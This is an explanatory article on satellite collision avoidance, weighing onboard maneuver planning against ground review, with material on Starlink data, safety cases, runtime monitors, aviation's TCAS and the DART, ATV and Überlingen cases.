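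The experiment was due to start in January 2024, but one of the four Starling satellites needed frequent software reboots. NASA moved the start to May 20 and planned to run the experiment until the end of the year. Besides the people with kill switches, NASA's CARA team watched every conjunction in case the process failed.

NASA later reported a maneuver in which Starling accepted responsibility for a conjunction with a Starlink satellite and resolved it autonomously. A NASA page revised in March 2026 calls the event a "conjunction simulation test". Neither account gives the total number of maneuvers or how often screening met the one-minute target.

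The result shows that the steps from submitting a path to firing a thruster can work together. It provides little evidence about what happens when both operators want to maneuver at once, or when hundreds of conjunctions are pending. NASA's later work on the same satellites tested other parts of onboard autonomy. In an extension called Starling 1.5+, according to NASA, the satellites used their star trackers to follow neighboring objects and tested new software for planning maneuvers onboard.

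### Who shares plans now

SpaceX has kept the experiment's screening service running. By January 2026, more than a dozen operators had joined a closed trial, and the company has since opened the service to others. It is free, but SpaceX provides its Stargaze warnings only to operators that share data about their own satellites (Breaking Defense, *SpaceX unveils Stargaze space tracking system*, 2026), which gives operators a good reason to share.

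The arrangement also makes operators depend on a company that many of them compete with. Newman and Hejduk suggest that a single screening computer could be placed in a neutral country, or that the US Department of Commerce could take over the role. The department's TraCSS already screens paths on demand, and its early test users included Eutelsat OneWeb, Iridium and Planet Labs as well as SpaceX, according to the Office of Space Commerce. If operators split between the two services, the services will have to exchange paths quickly, or the old delay will return for some pairs.

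SpaceX, which publishes its own trajectory predictions hourly, says in its July filing that operators of many other spacecraft on Space-Track.org provide no ephemeris or covariance. Some operators refuse to let others use the warnings from screening. Chinese and Russian operators run a significant portion of maneuverable satellites but often share neither trajectories nor contact details.

At a congress in Turkey in October 2026, Nicolls showed a chart of operators that withhold data. Sayers (2026), in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle*, reports that the chart also included some operators in the United States, Europe and Japan. Five of the ten objects that Starlink satellites avoided most often in the six months to May 2026 were Chinese. Those five accounted for 7,037 maneuvers, about half of the total for the ten.

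Contact between China and the United States has been limited. China complained to the United Nations that Starlink satellites had passed near its space station twice in 2021. According to The Space Review, the United States replied that neither pass had carried a significant probability of collision and that it knew of no Chinese attempt to make contact about them. Sayers reports that in October 2025 China and NASA worked together for the first time to avoid a collision, with neither side sharing more than it had to.

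When SpaceX cannot reach the other operator in a high-risk conjunction, it moves its own satellite. This works as long as the other satellite stays on its path. In the event with five hours' warning, the other satellite left its path, though not in reaction to Starlink. SpaceSail, a Chinese company, plans a constellation of more than 10,000 satellites. If its satellites avoid collisions automatically and it does not share their plans, SpaceX's default of moving its own satellite could put both satellites on a collision course, as in the two-satellite example.

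### Chain reactions inside one fleet

An operator knows the plans of all its own satellites, but a single fleet may still have a coordination problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* that avoidance maneuvers can spread through a constellation like a traffic jam. A satellite that changes speed to avoid debris gets closer to a neighbor, which then moves away and gets closer to the next satellite, and so on.

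Their model treats the satellites as a ring in which each one responds to the satellite ahead. Three numbers describe the response: α₁ is its sensitivity to the gap, α₂ to the satellite's own speed, and α₃ to changes in the relative speed. Suppose the speed of the satellite ahead varies slightly, rising and falling at frequency s. The variation in the next satellite's speed is larger or smaller by a factor H, where

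H² = (α₁² + α₃²s²) / ((α₁ − s²)² + α₂²s²)

The disturbance does not grow if H is at most 1 at every frequency. Multiplying out and canceling leaves s² + α₂² − α₃² − 2α₁ ≥ 0. This has to hold even for very slow variations, when s² is close to zero, so the condition is

α₂² − α₃² − 2α₁ ≥ 0

Chen and colleagues prove that the modeled constellation is stable at any size only if its response meets this condition. A satellite does not meet it if it reacts strongly to a shrinking gap but weakly to speed. If each satellite enlarges the disturbance by 10 percent, the disturbance is almost seven times as large after 20 satellites.

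The Starlink estimates of α₁, α₂ and α₃ come from 14.4 billion published position records from 5,309 satellites, covering December 2022 to January 2024, along with public orbit data and 16.8 million conjunction reports. For most of that time, α₁ was about a hundred times larger than α₂² or α₃², so Starlink failed the condition by a wide margin.

They then searched the data for chains of maneuvers. They traced 22 further maneuvers to a Starlink satellite's avoidance of a NASA weather satellite in June 2023, and 27 to the avoidance of one fragment of Cosmos 1408, which Russia destroyed in a weapons test. The longest chain had 41 maneuvers. They concluded that Starlink satellites maneuver mostly to avoid other Starlink satellites. They attributed 81.4 percent of maneuvers to chains, but described this figure in one place as a share of the maneuvers between Starlink satellites and in another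 as a share of all Starlink maneuvers.

The proof is sound for the model, but the evidence that Starlink satellites behave this way is weaker. Chen and colleagues count a maneuver as the start of a chain if the collision risk was high enough and the orbit's average radius differed from its predicted value by at least 1 km. Changing the radius by 1 km takes a burn of about 55 cm per second, while a few centimeters per second is often enough to avoid a collision. Some of the maneuvers they counted may therefore have been made for other reasons.

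A neighbor counts as part of the chain if the gap shrinks and the neighbor later slows down. But some of the small routine burns that keep Starlink satellites in their boxes would fit this pattern by chance. These burns also move each satellite back toward its own place, which would reduce the growth of a disturbance. The model does not include this effect.

SpaceX's filings don't include enough data to confirm or refute the finding. They list the ten objects that the fleet avoided most often, but those account for only a small share of the maneuvers, and the company gives no breakdown of the rest. No Starlink satellite is on the list, but none would be even if 80 percent of all maneuvers were between Starlink satellites. Each of the roughly 9,800 satellites would then be the object avoided only about 17 times in six months, whereas the tenth object on the list was avoided 1,041 times.

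The filings cast doubt on the predicted damage. Chen and colleagues estimate that chains waste 79.5 percent of the network's lifetime, assuming each satellite has enough propellant for 350 maneuvers. At the 2026 rate of 42 maneuvers a year, that propellant would last more than eight years, but Starlink satellites typically serve for about five.

SpaceX could settle whether the chains are real by reporting how many of its maneuvers involve two of its own satellites. Chen and colleagues propose that each satellite also respond to the one behind it, so that neighbors on both sides share the adjustment. When they replayed a year of Starlink's encounters with outside objects, this rule cut extra maneuvers by about 80 percent. SpaceX could adopt it without the agreement of other operators because it already has the planned path of every satellite in its fleet.

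## The safety case for deciding onboard

Before an operator lets its satellites move without review, a regulator or insurer can reasonably ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case is much easier to defend for a narrow use, such as avoiding cataloged debris with warnings less than 12 hours old, than for avoiding everything in low Earth orbit. SpaceX has published some of the evidence that a safety case for Starlink would need, but not a complete case.

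Ground review sometimes fails too, so an operator that relies on it should have to produce comparable evidence for it. The table lists six claims and the evidence that would support each.

| Claim | Evidence needed for onboard decisions | What is public about Starlink | Equivalent for ground review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator has identified the hazards | A log of hazards with a remedy for each | Causes of 22 failed avoidance cases | Counts of missed contacts, lost messages and late decisions |
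| The satellite knows its own state | Predictions compared with later measurements | Hourly predictions that outsiders can check | Age and accuracy of the last position sent down |
| Its data are fresh enough | Age of the data at every decision | Three outages of the military's website; one late warning handled within an hour | Age of the data when the command reaches the satellite |
| The maneuver lowers total risk | Summed Pc before and after each burn | Maneuver counts and the threshold | The same sums for plans that analysts changed |
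| Faults are caught | Tests with deliberately introduced faults | General descriptions of the process | Share of planted errors that analysts find |
| The fleet cannot fail all at once | Staged updates, independent backups, trials without the ground | General descriptions of the process | Backup control centers and drills |

### Hazards on both sides

An onboard system can act on a wrong position, an outdated warning or a covariance that is too small. Its software can contain a bug, and its thruster can misfire. Ground review shares most of these hazards, and it can also fail because a satellite misses a contact, a message gets lost or an overloaded analyst answers too late.

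Suppose an operator requires human approval, and 1 percent of necessary maneuvers fail because of a missed contact, 1 percent because of a lost message and 2 percent because an analyst is late. If the average Pc is 10⁻⁵, this total failure rate of about 4 percent adds 4 × 10⁻⁷ to the collision risk of each conjunction. Review has to prevent at least that much risk to be worthwhile. If a flawed plan creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, reviewers have to catch at least one flawed plan in every 2,500. The comparison changes under a human veto, because a lost message then lets the maneuver go ahead.

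These percentages are invented because operators seldom publish such counts for ground review. SpaceX counted 22 failures in 207,152 maneuvers, or about 0.01 percent, but that includes only the failures the company noticed and classified. All 22 came from missing or poor data, which would also have misled an analyst. Unless reviewers had obtained better data, ground review would not have prevented these failures and would have added its own.

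An operator can measure how well its analysts catch errors by planting flawed plans among the real ones, as airports do by adding fake images of weapons to security screeners' X-ray displays. The same flawed plans could test an automatic checker.

### Knowing where everything is

A satellite-navigation receiver usually gives a good position, but the planner also needs an honest estimate of its uncertainty. To test this, an operator compares old predictions with later measurements. If e is the error in a predicted position and C is the covariance issued with it, then

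eᵀ C⁻¹ e

should average 3 over many predictions, because position has three components. An average of 12 would mean that the stated standard deviations were only half as large as they should be. Outsiders can run a version of this test on Starlink because SpaceX publishes its predictions.

The onboard system that Oliveira and colleagues propose has its own navigation receiver, separate from the satellite's attitude and orbit control system. They chose this so that the system would fit many kinds of satellite, but it also lets the software check one receiver against the other and plan no burn if they disagree. Jamming the navigation signals could still make both receivers fail at once.

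Newman and Hejduk call it irresponsible to execute a maneuver without first screening it for dangerous approaches. To screen its own path, an onboard planner needs recent warnings and advance notice of other operators' burns, as well as fresh data about its own satellite. The safety case therefore depends partly on promises by other companies. The safety case also needs a rule for old data. For example, the planner might stop making routine burns once its newest warnings are 24 hours old, and keep to the path its operator last announced.

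### Lowering the total risk

A planner that checks each conjunction separately against a threshold can increase the total collision risk. Suppose a satellite faces one conjunction with a Pc of 4 × 10⁻⁷, above SpaceX's threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁷. The planner finds a path with five conjunctions of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ each. Each is below the threshold, but their sum is 1.45 × 10⁻⁶, more than three times the original risk.

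When the individual collision probabilities are small, their sum is close to the total risk, so the total is easy to calculate onboard. The operator should record this sum for both the original path and the new one, including objects the satellite would meet well after the burn. SpaceX reports how often its satellites maneuver but not how much each maneuver reduces risk. NASA recommends that an avoidance maneuver cut Pc by 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 32.

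### What a clean record proves

Starlink satellites made 355,848 avoidance maneuvers in the year to May 2026, and there is no publicly known collision between one of them and another tracked object. Lawler (2026), in *A new CRASH Clock measures the chance of satellite collisions*, notes that no two satellites have collided since 2009 and attributes this to careful constellation design, maneuvers and some luck.

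If every maneuver left the same probability p of a collision, the chance of no collisions in n maneuvers would be

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If each maneuver has a collision probability p, the chance of seeing no collisions in n maneuvers falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, which is the basis of the 3/n rule for random checks. With 355,848 maneuvers, the 95 percent upper bound on p is therefore 8.4 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 119,000, which is 28 times SpaceX's threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁷. The true probability may be far lower, but a year without collisions is too little evidence to establish that. Lowering the bound to the threshold would take 10 million maneuvers without a collision, or 24 years at the latest rate.

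Whether the record shows that the maneuvers helped depends on how dangerous the conjunctions were beforehand. The average Pc before a maneuver can be estimated by assuming that predicted passes are spread evenly over the encounter plane, that the combined radius of the two objects is 10 m, and that the spacecraft maneuvers whenever Pc exceeds 3 × 10⁻⁷.

| Combined σ | Average Pc before the maneuver | Collisions expected in the year if no satellite had moved | Chance of none anyway |
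|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 53 | Practically zero |
| 1 km | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 | 3% |
| 5 km | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.3 | 73% |

The year without collisions is very strong evidence that the maneuvers worked if the objects were well tracked, but if they were poorly tracked, the fleet would probably have had no collisions even without maneuvering. The fleet encounters a mixture of well and poorly tracked objects, and SpaceX also maneuvers for passes that breach its miss-distance criteria, so the strength of the evidence depends on figures that the company has not published. The most useful figure would be the average Pc before each maneuver.

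Counting near misses would also help, because a count much higher than expected would reveal a problem long before a collision did. If every maneuver left a collision probability of exactly 3 × 10⁻⁷, SpaceX should expect about 11 passes within 100 m in a year.

A clean record is also evidence only about the conditions that occurred, including the software versions that flew and the solar weather of that year. It does not show how much the onboard planner contributed compared with the screening service, the people who set the threshold, and the other operators who kept to their announced paths.

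### Small risks across a large fleet

Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, argues that a large fleet faces a serious risk of collision even with excellent avoidance. Lewis told Pultarova that a maneuver reduces the probability of a collision to about one in a million, which is negligible for a single maneuver. But an operator that makes a million such maneuvers should expect one collision on average, and the chance of at least one is 63 percent. Lewis expects Starlink to pass a million maneuvers in total as early as June 2027 and to make more than a million a year by 2030.

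One in a million per maneuver may be too pessimistic, because Starlink's software accepts a new path only if each conjunction on it meets the threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁷. If each maneuver left one conjunction at that threshold, a million maneuvers would still carry a 26 percent chance of a collision.

Conjunctions below the threshold add to the total because the satellites do nothing about them. Lewis and Skelton, in *Safety Considerations for Large Constellations of Satellites*, estimate the annual chance of a collision from all of a fleet's conjunctions. If N is their number and P̄ is their average Pc after any maneuvers, the chance of at least one collision in a year is

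1 − e^(−N·P̄)

They found that some existing constellations face more than a 10 percent chance of a collision each year, even after their maneuvers. Their data for 2022 contain 1.6 million predicted Starlink conjunctions with an average Pc of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶. They divided the number of conjunctions by three, because the public catalog produces too many, and reduced the average Pc by a factor of about three to account for maneuvers. The formula then gives an annual chance of about 41 percent for the fleet. For a single satellite with 610 predicted conjunctions, it gives about 1 in 5,000, so an operator that looks only at single satellites would miss the risk to the fleet.

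The 41 percent estimate is probably too high. The public service that supplied the data reports the maximum Pc for each conjunction, which usually overstates the danger, and the warnings also tend to be based on overestimates of object size. The absence of collisions also suggests a lower risk. If the risk had been 41 percent in each of the four years from 2022 through 2025, the chance of no collision would have been only about 12 percent, and the fleet was growing. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has argued that such totals may reflect the modeling method more than any actual risk. It generally treats the collision risk of satellites that can maneuver as zero or near zero. That goes too far, because even a very small risk can matter when multiplied by a million.

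A safety case therefore needs a limit for the whole fleet as well as a threshold for each conjunction. Suppose an operator accepted a 1 percent chance of a collision per year. At Starlink's latest rate of about 414,000 maneuvers a year, the risk remaining after each maneuver could average at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, a twelfth of the present threshold, even with no other source of risk.

Ground review would do little about this problem, because the remaining risk comes from the number of conjunctions and the quality of the tracking. Lewis proposes keeping constellations at separate altitudes. Altitude also affects the damage a collision would do. Universe Today's *Are Mega-Constellations Sleepwalking Low Earth Orbit into Runaway Chaos?* describes a 2026 paper in which Lewis modeled planned constellations with active collision avoidance. More than half exceeded a threshold beyond which fragments would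 keep increasing, at least for a time. Even a fleet of 528 satellites exceeded it, because it would fly high enough for debris to last much longer.

### DART and ATV

NASA's DART mission shows the importance of an independent check on decisions made onboard. NASA launched DART, the Demonstration for Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, in April 2005 to approach a small communications satellite called MUBLCOM. Controllers could watch DART's telemetry but could not send it commands. About 11 hours into a planned 24-hour mission, it collided with MUBLCOM.

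NASA's mishap investigation, summarized publicly in 2006, traced the failure to navigation data. DART's satellite-navigation receiver measured velocity with a constant error of about 0.6 m/s. When the estimated and measured positions drifted too far apart, the software reset itself using the faulty velocity. This happened about every three minutes, and the repeated corrections used up the propellant. The team had known about the receiver's error but had not installed a fix. It had also assumed perfect velocity measurements in its preflight simulations.

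DART also missed a waypoint that would have switched its optical sensor to a mode that gave accurate distances. Just before the impact, the navigation software placed DART 130 m from MUBLCOM and moving away at 0.3 m/s, when DART was actually closing at 1.5 m/s. The avoidance logic activated 83 seconds before the collision, but it used the same navigation data and could not steer DART clear. Both spacecraft survived because the impact was slow.

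Controllers might have prevented the collision with a ground command if they had recognized the problem in time. But the more basic flaw was that one wrong input caused both the planner and its protection to fail. An analyst reviewing the same telemetry could have made the same mistake.

ESA designed its ATV cargo ship, which first flew to the International Space Station in 2008, to survive that kind of fault. Three main computers compared their results and outvoted one that differed. A separate safety computer, with its own software, monitored the approach and could take control, push the ship away from the station and point its solar panels at the Sun. During the last few hundred meters, the ship steered with one type of optical sensor and checked its approach with another. The station's crew could also trigger the avoidance maneuver with a button.

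ESA tested this before the ship came near the station. On March 14, 2008, the safety computer took over from the main computers in orbit and carried out the avoidance maneuver. Simulations alone could not have proved that the backup could take control in space. The ship then made two practice approaches and docked on April 3. All five ATVs eventually docked safely.

Neither mission closely resembles debris avoidance. A rendezvous takes hours at walking pace, with the target in view, and moving away is nearly always safe. A satellite that meets a fragment at 10 km per second cannot detect it in time, so an independent check has to come from a second tracking source. Starlink satellites now receive warnings based on both military tracking and SpaceX's Stargaze. If the planner compared the two sources before each burn, it could find some errors in either.

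### A simple monitor for a complex planner

ATV's arrangement is a form of runtime assurance. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version in 2001, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller normally runs the system, while a simple one stands by. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after the complex controller's next action. If not, the simple controller takes over. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller thoroughly, which is much easier than verifying the whole system. US Air Force F-16s have used a system of this kind since 2014. It continually predicts an escape maneuver and, if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it automatically at the last moment.

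On a satellite, the planner could be an optimizer or even a learned policy. The monitor might allow a burn only if:

- the warnings are recent enough and two measurements of the satellite's position agree
- the change in velocity is below a fixed limit
- the new path stays inside the volume that the ground has screened
- the summed risk on the new path is lower than on the old one

The difficult part is choosing a fallback for when the monitor rejects a burn. An F-16 can pull up, but a satellite that cancels an avoidance burn stays on the path the burn was meant to change. The added risk is usually small. If the monitor wrongly blocked one burn in 1,000 and the average Pc was 10⁻⁵, it would add only 10⁻⁸ to the collision probability per maneuver. But for a conjunction with a Pc of 1 in 100, doing nothing is a poor fallback. For such cases, the ground could upload a prescreened burn for the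 monitor to use if it rejects the planner's.

A monitor also cannot detect a false input that looks reasonable, such as a covariance that another operator has understated. The fault detection and recovery in Oliveira and colleagues' onboard design deals with faults in the satellite itself. Wrong data from outside need a separate remedy, such as software that assumes a minimum σ for any operator whose past predictions have been poor.

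### How aircraft software won acceptance

Aviation already relies on software to choose avoidance maneuvers, although pilots usually carry them out. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how two such systems were approved. TCAS, which large airliners must carry, interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and instructs the pilot to climb or descend. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up the best advice in a table that engineers optimized in advance.

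Developers first needed a realistic model of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. For ACAS X, they built one from nine months of radar tracks that covered much of the continental United States. The model generates artificial encounters with the same mix of speeds, altitudes and turns as real traffic. Engineers then simulate each encounter with and without the avoidance system and calculate

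risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

A near collision means two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten would be an actual collision, so counting near collisions gives engineers more data from the same number of simulations. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a near collision by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of about 0.13) if one aircraft has it, and about 62 (about 0.016) if both do and their pilots follow its advice.

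Very rare failures would take billions of ordinary simulations to find. Engineers instead simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur in reality and correct for this afterwards. If they make a certain kind of encounter 1,000 times as common, they count each failure in it as a thousandth of a failure. They also use software that searches for the most likely ways the system could fail.

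The ACAS X team needed flight tests as well as simulation. It flew 279 scripted encounters, which revealed performance problems and helped correct the simulator. In a later nine-month trial, the system flew across the United States in ordinary traffic, and the team had to adjust its alerts and tracking again. Regulators, manufacturers, airlines and unions of pilots and controllers agreed on a common standard, and outside groups evaluated the system. Aviation authorities then certified the equipment and its installation. Both systems broadcast every instruction to maneuver, so researchers and regulators can keep looking for problems in service.

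Satellite operators could copy much of this. Lewis and Skelton cite a dataset of nearly 3 million unique conjunctions from 2016 through 2021, and engineers could start from such records to build an encounter model. The model would have to include false covariances, unannounced burns and sudden changes in drag, because engineers who assumed perfect data would repeat the DART team's mistake. Engineers could run the same encounters with an onboard planner, with ground review and with no maneuvers, then compare the risk ratios.

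The simulation would also need a model of the reviewers. The designers of TCAS assumed that pilots respond after five seconds, while the designers of ACAS X treated the delay as random. For ground review, the model should include analysts who answer late or never, as well as conflicting instructions. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instructions, which contradicted TCAS. Under current procedures, pilots follow the onboard system when the two conflict. An operator that uses both onboard planning and ground commands needs an equally clear rule about which takes priority.

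The comparison with TCAS is imperfect because a satellite's planner usually gets the other object's position from the same warnings the ground uses. TCAS measures the other aircraft's distance itself and works independently of air traffic control, so it can catch a controller's mistake. The planner can protect against a slow or absent reviewer, but not against an error in those warnings.

### When the whole fleet fails together

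If satellites fail independently, a large fleet loses a few at a time and the rest can avoid them, but a shared cause can disable thousands at once. A shared cause can also disable a system and its backup together. Suppose an onboard planner and its ground backup each fail in 1 of 100 cases. If a tenth of those failures have a cause that affects both, they fail together in about 1 of 1,000 cases, roughly ten times as often as if their failures were independent.

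Software updates are an obvious shared cause of failure. In July 2025, a failure in the software running Starlink's core network interrupted internet service worldwide for about two and a half hours, according to SpaceX's Michael Nicolls. That outage concerned customers' connections, not collision avoidance, but it shows how far one fault can spread.

Operators can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it on a few satellites first. At 42 maneuvers per satellite a year, 100 Starlink satellites make about 80 maneuvers in a week. If all 80 go well, the operator can be 95 percent confident only that the new version fails in fewer than about 4 percent of cases. With 1,000 satellites over four weeks, that upper limit falls to about 0.1 percent, which could still mean one bad maneuver a day across the whole fleet. Staged updates catch gross errors, but the operator needs simulation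 and an independent monitor to catch the rest. The operator can also keep the older version on part of the fleet for longer.

Ground systems with central software have the same weakness. A bad update can cause a ground planner to send wrong commands to every satellite, and a fault in a shared display can mislead every analyst.

An intruder could do more damage than a software bug by choosing when to act. In February 2022, attackers got into the management network of Viasat's KA-SAT internet service and disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems with commands that looked legitimate. The satellite kept working. An intruder with access to a fleet's control system might raise the maneuver threshold, switch off avoidance or order burns. An onboard monitor with fixed limits could reject some of those commands. An abort channel, such as Starling's kill switches, protects against faulty software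 but gives an intruder another way to interfere. The operator could require separate authorization to disable more than a few satellites at a time.

Solar storms affect every operator at once. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit maneuvered to offset increased drag during three days of the May 2024 storm, and that position uncertainties in such conditions can easily reach several kilometers. According to TechSpot's *The "Crash Clock" shows how close we are*, some predicted positions shifted by kilometers within hours.

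Such errors can keep a threshold from triggering, as they did for about half of Iridium's conjunctions in that storm. SpaceX's lower threshold tolerates more uncertainty, but a severe enough storm could keep it from triggering too. Nothing would seem to be wrong, because the software would be following its rule correctly.

A satellite can measure the effect of drag on its own orbit and replan within minutes, which gives onboard software some advantage over a ground process that takes hours. But it cannot measure the drag on debris. During a severe geomagnetic storm, human analysts would have the same poor data and far more cases than usual. They can contribute most beforehand, by deciding when satellites should suspend optional burns and how the software should treat very uncertain predictions. The 1859 storm was at least twice as intense as that of May 2024, so a test against recent storms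 would not cover the worst case.

### If the ground goes silent

Thiele and colleagues devised the CRASH Clock, which estimates the expected time until two tracked objects in low Earth orbit come close enough that they might collide, if all satellites stopped maneuvering and could no longer control their orientation. Their latest value, for May 4, 2026, is 2.5 days. The Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* (2026), a page that tracks the figure, gives 164 days for the start of 2018 and 6.8 days for the start of 2025.

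The calculation treats objects a little like molecules in a gas. It divides low orbit into shells 1 km thick and works out how often randomly moving objects in each shell would meet. If τ is the clock's value, the chance of at least one such approach within a time t is

1 − e^(−t/τ)

With τ at 2.5 days, this is 33 percent after one day and 55 percent after two. A simulation using the actual orbits from June 2025 agreed with the formula's encounter rates to within a factor of two. In the first three hours of the simulation, a satellite and a piece of debris passed less than 30 m apart.

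The result depends strongly on what counts as a possible collision. The standard version uses distances of 10 m between two satellites, 5 m between a satellite and debris, and 10 cm between two pieces of debris. Reducing the first two distances to 4.8 m and 2.4 m raises the value for June 2025 from 5.5 days to 23. The method has also changed. Live Science's *Orbiting satellites could start crashing into one another* reported 2.8 days for the end of 2025, whereas the institute's revised figure for late January 2026 is 3.8 days. The long decline is much better established than any single value.

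Losing the ground segment would be less severe than the event the clock describes. Satellites that plan onboard would still control their orientation and avoid the objects in their last upload. They would also stay in their assigned positions, which may matter more because the clock has depended mostly on encounters between satellites since about 2020. A Starlink satellite can avoid its neighbors by staying in its assigned box, without new warnings.

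The June 2025 figures give a rough idea of the possible benefit. The expected time to a potential collision was 5.5 days for all objects and about 6 days for encounters involving a Starlink satellite, so most potential collisions involved Starlink. If Starlink satellites had continued to avoid everything while all others drifted, the expected time would have been roughly one to two months. That is an upper limit on the benefit, since an onboard planner can't avoid everything and its warnings get older every hour.

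How quickly its performance would decline is unknown. Starlink's planner looks 48 hours ahead, but new debris, drag and other operators' burns would start to make its predictions wrong much sooner. The three failures that SpaceX attributed to outages of the military's website show that even a temporary loss of warnings can matter. Deciding onboard would give no protection if a fault in the onboard software caused the emergency.

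An operator could measure the decline without risking a satellite by replaying a month of recorded warnings in a simulator, stopping the uploads at random times, and letting the onboard software continue with the data it already had. Comparing its choices with later tracking data would show how many dangerous conjunctions it missed after 6, 24 and 48 hours. The same replay could include a ground team that loses its links for the same lengths of time.

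## Who authorizes a maneuver and who answers for it

An operator can show that its software plans safe maneuvers without establishing who authorized the software to carry them out. Oktenli warns that a fleet's risk threshold can become authorization for the software to maneuver before anyone at the operator notices.

### A probability is not a permission

Pc is an estimate, and competent analysts can disagree about it. In April 2021, the EU's tracking service put the chance of a collision between a defunct weather satellite and a spent rocket stage at 1 in 5, while other analyses put it at 1 in 50, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). Neither object could maneuver, and they passed each other safely. Both estimates were far above any operator's threshold for maneuvering, but in an ordinary conjunction a tenfold disagreement can change the decision. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, an operator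 would maneuver at an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ but not at 3 × 10⁻⁵.

Software that calculates the probability of collision (Pc), compares it with a threshold and fires the thruster turns "a measurement into a mandate", in Oktenli's words. People made the judgments behind the maneuver months or years earlier, when they wrote the code or bought the system. Two conjunctions with the same Pc may also need different responses, for instance if one involves a crewed spacecraft, old data or a satellite with little fuel left.

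Oktenli therefore wants operators to keep three layers separate:

| Layer | What it settles | Who or what supplies it for a satellite that plans onboard |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Where the objects may be, and how uncertain that is | Tracking networks, screening services and the satellite's own receiver |
| Decision | Which option is best, given the risk, timing and cost | The onboard planner |
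| Authority | Which maneuvers the software may start, and who can veto, widen or end that permission | The people who set the operator's policy |

This is a good argument against a threshold that nobody meant as a permission, but it is weaker against one that an operator deliberately adopted as the condition for pre-authorized maneuvers. SpaceX has told its regulator that its satellites will maneuver when the collision probability exceeds 3 × 10⁻⁷, so it can hardly have granted that authority by accident. A written grant could still limit the size of the burn and the age of the data, name the person who approved the grant, and set an expiry date.

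### Small and reversible maneuvers

Oktenli opposes requiring human approval for every small correction, because in a large fleet that requirement could itself be dangerous. Software could make low-consequence, reversible adjustments to a satellite's position within defined limits. Larger moves, burns near protected regions and cases where the other operator's intentions are unclear would need stronger evidence, coordination or fresh human approval.

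Few burns are easily reversible. A satellite that speeds up by 1 cm/s and slows down by the same amount a day later returns to its old orbit, but about 2.6 km behind where it would have been. To regain that position, it would have to slow down by 2 cm/s instead of 1, wait another day, and then speed up by 1 cm/s.

The size of a burn also doesn't reliably predict its consequences. In the earlier example of two satellites meeting head-on, two modest maneuvers together created a collision course. A size limit protects against runaway software, but permission to maneuver should depend mainly on whether the new path has passed screening against other operators' current plans.

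### When the data are poor and time is short

Oktenli's most distinctive proposal is what he calls "authority contraction", which would give the software less freedom to act when data get old, covariances deteriorate, models disagree or operators cannot reach each other. Under his proposal, a shortage of time would not be a reason to increase that freedom.

Suppose a satellite loses its ground link two hours before it is due to pass a debris fragment. The last warning gave a miss distance of 100 m and a position uncertainty (σ) of 200 m. Its tracking data are now a day and a half old, so the software raises σ to 600 m. With a combined radius of 10 m, the collision probability (Pc) is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. A burn of 4.6 cm/s would move the satellite 1 km farther from the fragment, but nobody has screened the new path. If the satellite flies that path for 12 hours in a band with 1,000 other satellites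 on independent paths, the chance of hitting one of them is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵.

| Choice | Risk from the fragment | Added risk on the new path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the current path | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | None | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Make the unscreened burn | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Make an equal burn that the ground screened earlier | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Close to none | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

A rule that withdrew all authority once the data were a day old would force the satellite to do nothing, which is the worst of the three choices. A better rule would allow the burn only if it lowers the risk from the fragment by more than it adds elsewhere. The satellite's authority would still shrink as the data aged, because an unscreened path gets riskier the longer the satellite has to fly it. If the original Pc had been 2 × 10⁻⁵, for example, the unscreened burn could not have helped.

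Oktenli allows this, since the satellite may still carry out "the safest response already authorized for degraded evidence". Much of the proposal's safety depends on that exception. Someone has to prepare the fallback burn, screen it and upload it while the link still works. An operator that provides no fallback and forbids unscreened burns accepts an extra risk of about 9 × 10⁻⁵ in this case. That risk may be worth accepting for protection against faulty software, but the operator should accept it knowingly.

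If the other object is an active satellite, a screened burn may not prevent a collision, because the other satellite might maneuver too. Aircraft have the same problem, and TCAS solves it by telling one aircraft to climb and the other to descend.

### Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working two stations alone. Maintenance had disabled part of the center's conflict warning system and its main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not get through.

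The Zurich controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew followed TCAS, but the Russian crew followed the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions and repeated his own. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

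German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Regulators then stated explicitly that TCAS takes priority. That rule makes sense because TCAS makes its own measurements and had given the two crews compatible instructions. The controller's plan would probably have worked too if the DHL plane had stayed level. The planes collided because the DHL crew followed TCAS while the other crew followed the controller.

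A satellite's planner usually has neither of these advantages, and the ground team may know about a plan that has not reached the satellite. The Überlingen collision therefore gives little support for letting the onboard system prevail in orbit. It is a good argument for agreeing, before an emergency, to follow whichever instruction the other side is also relying on.

### A late "hold"

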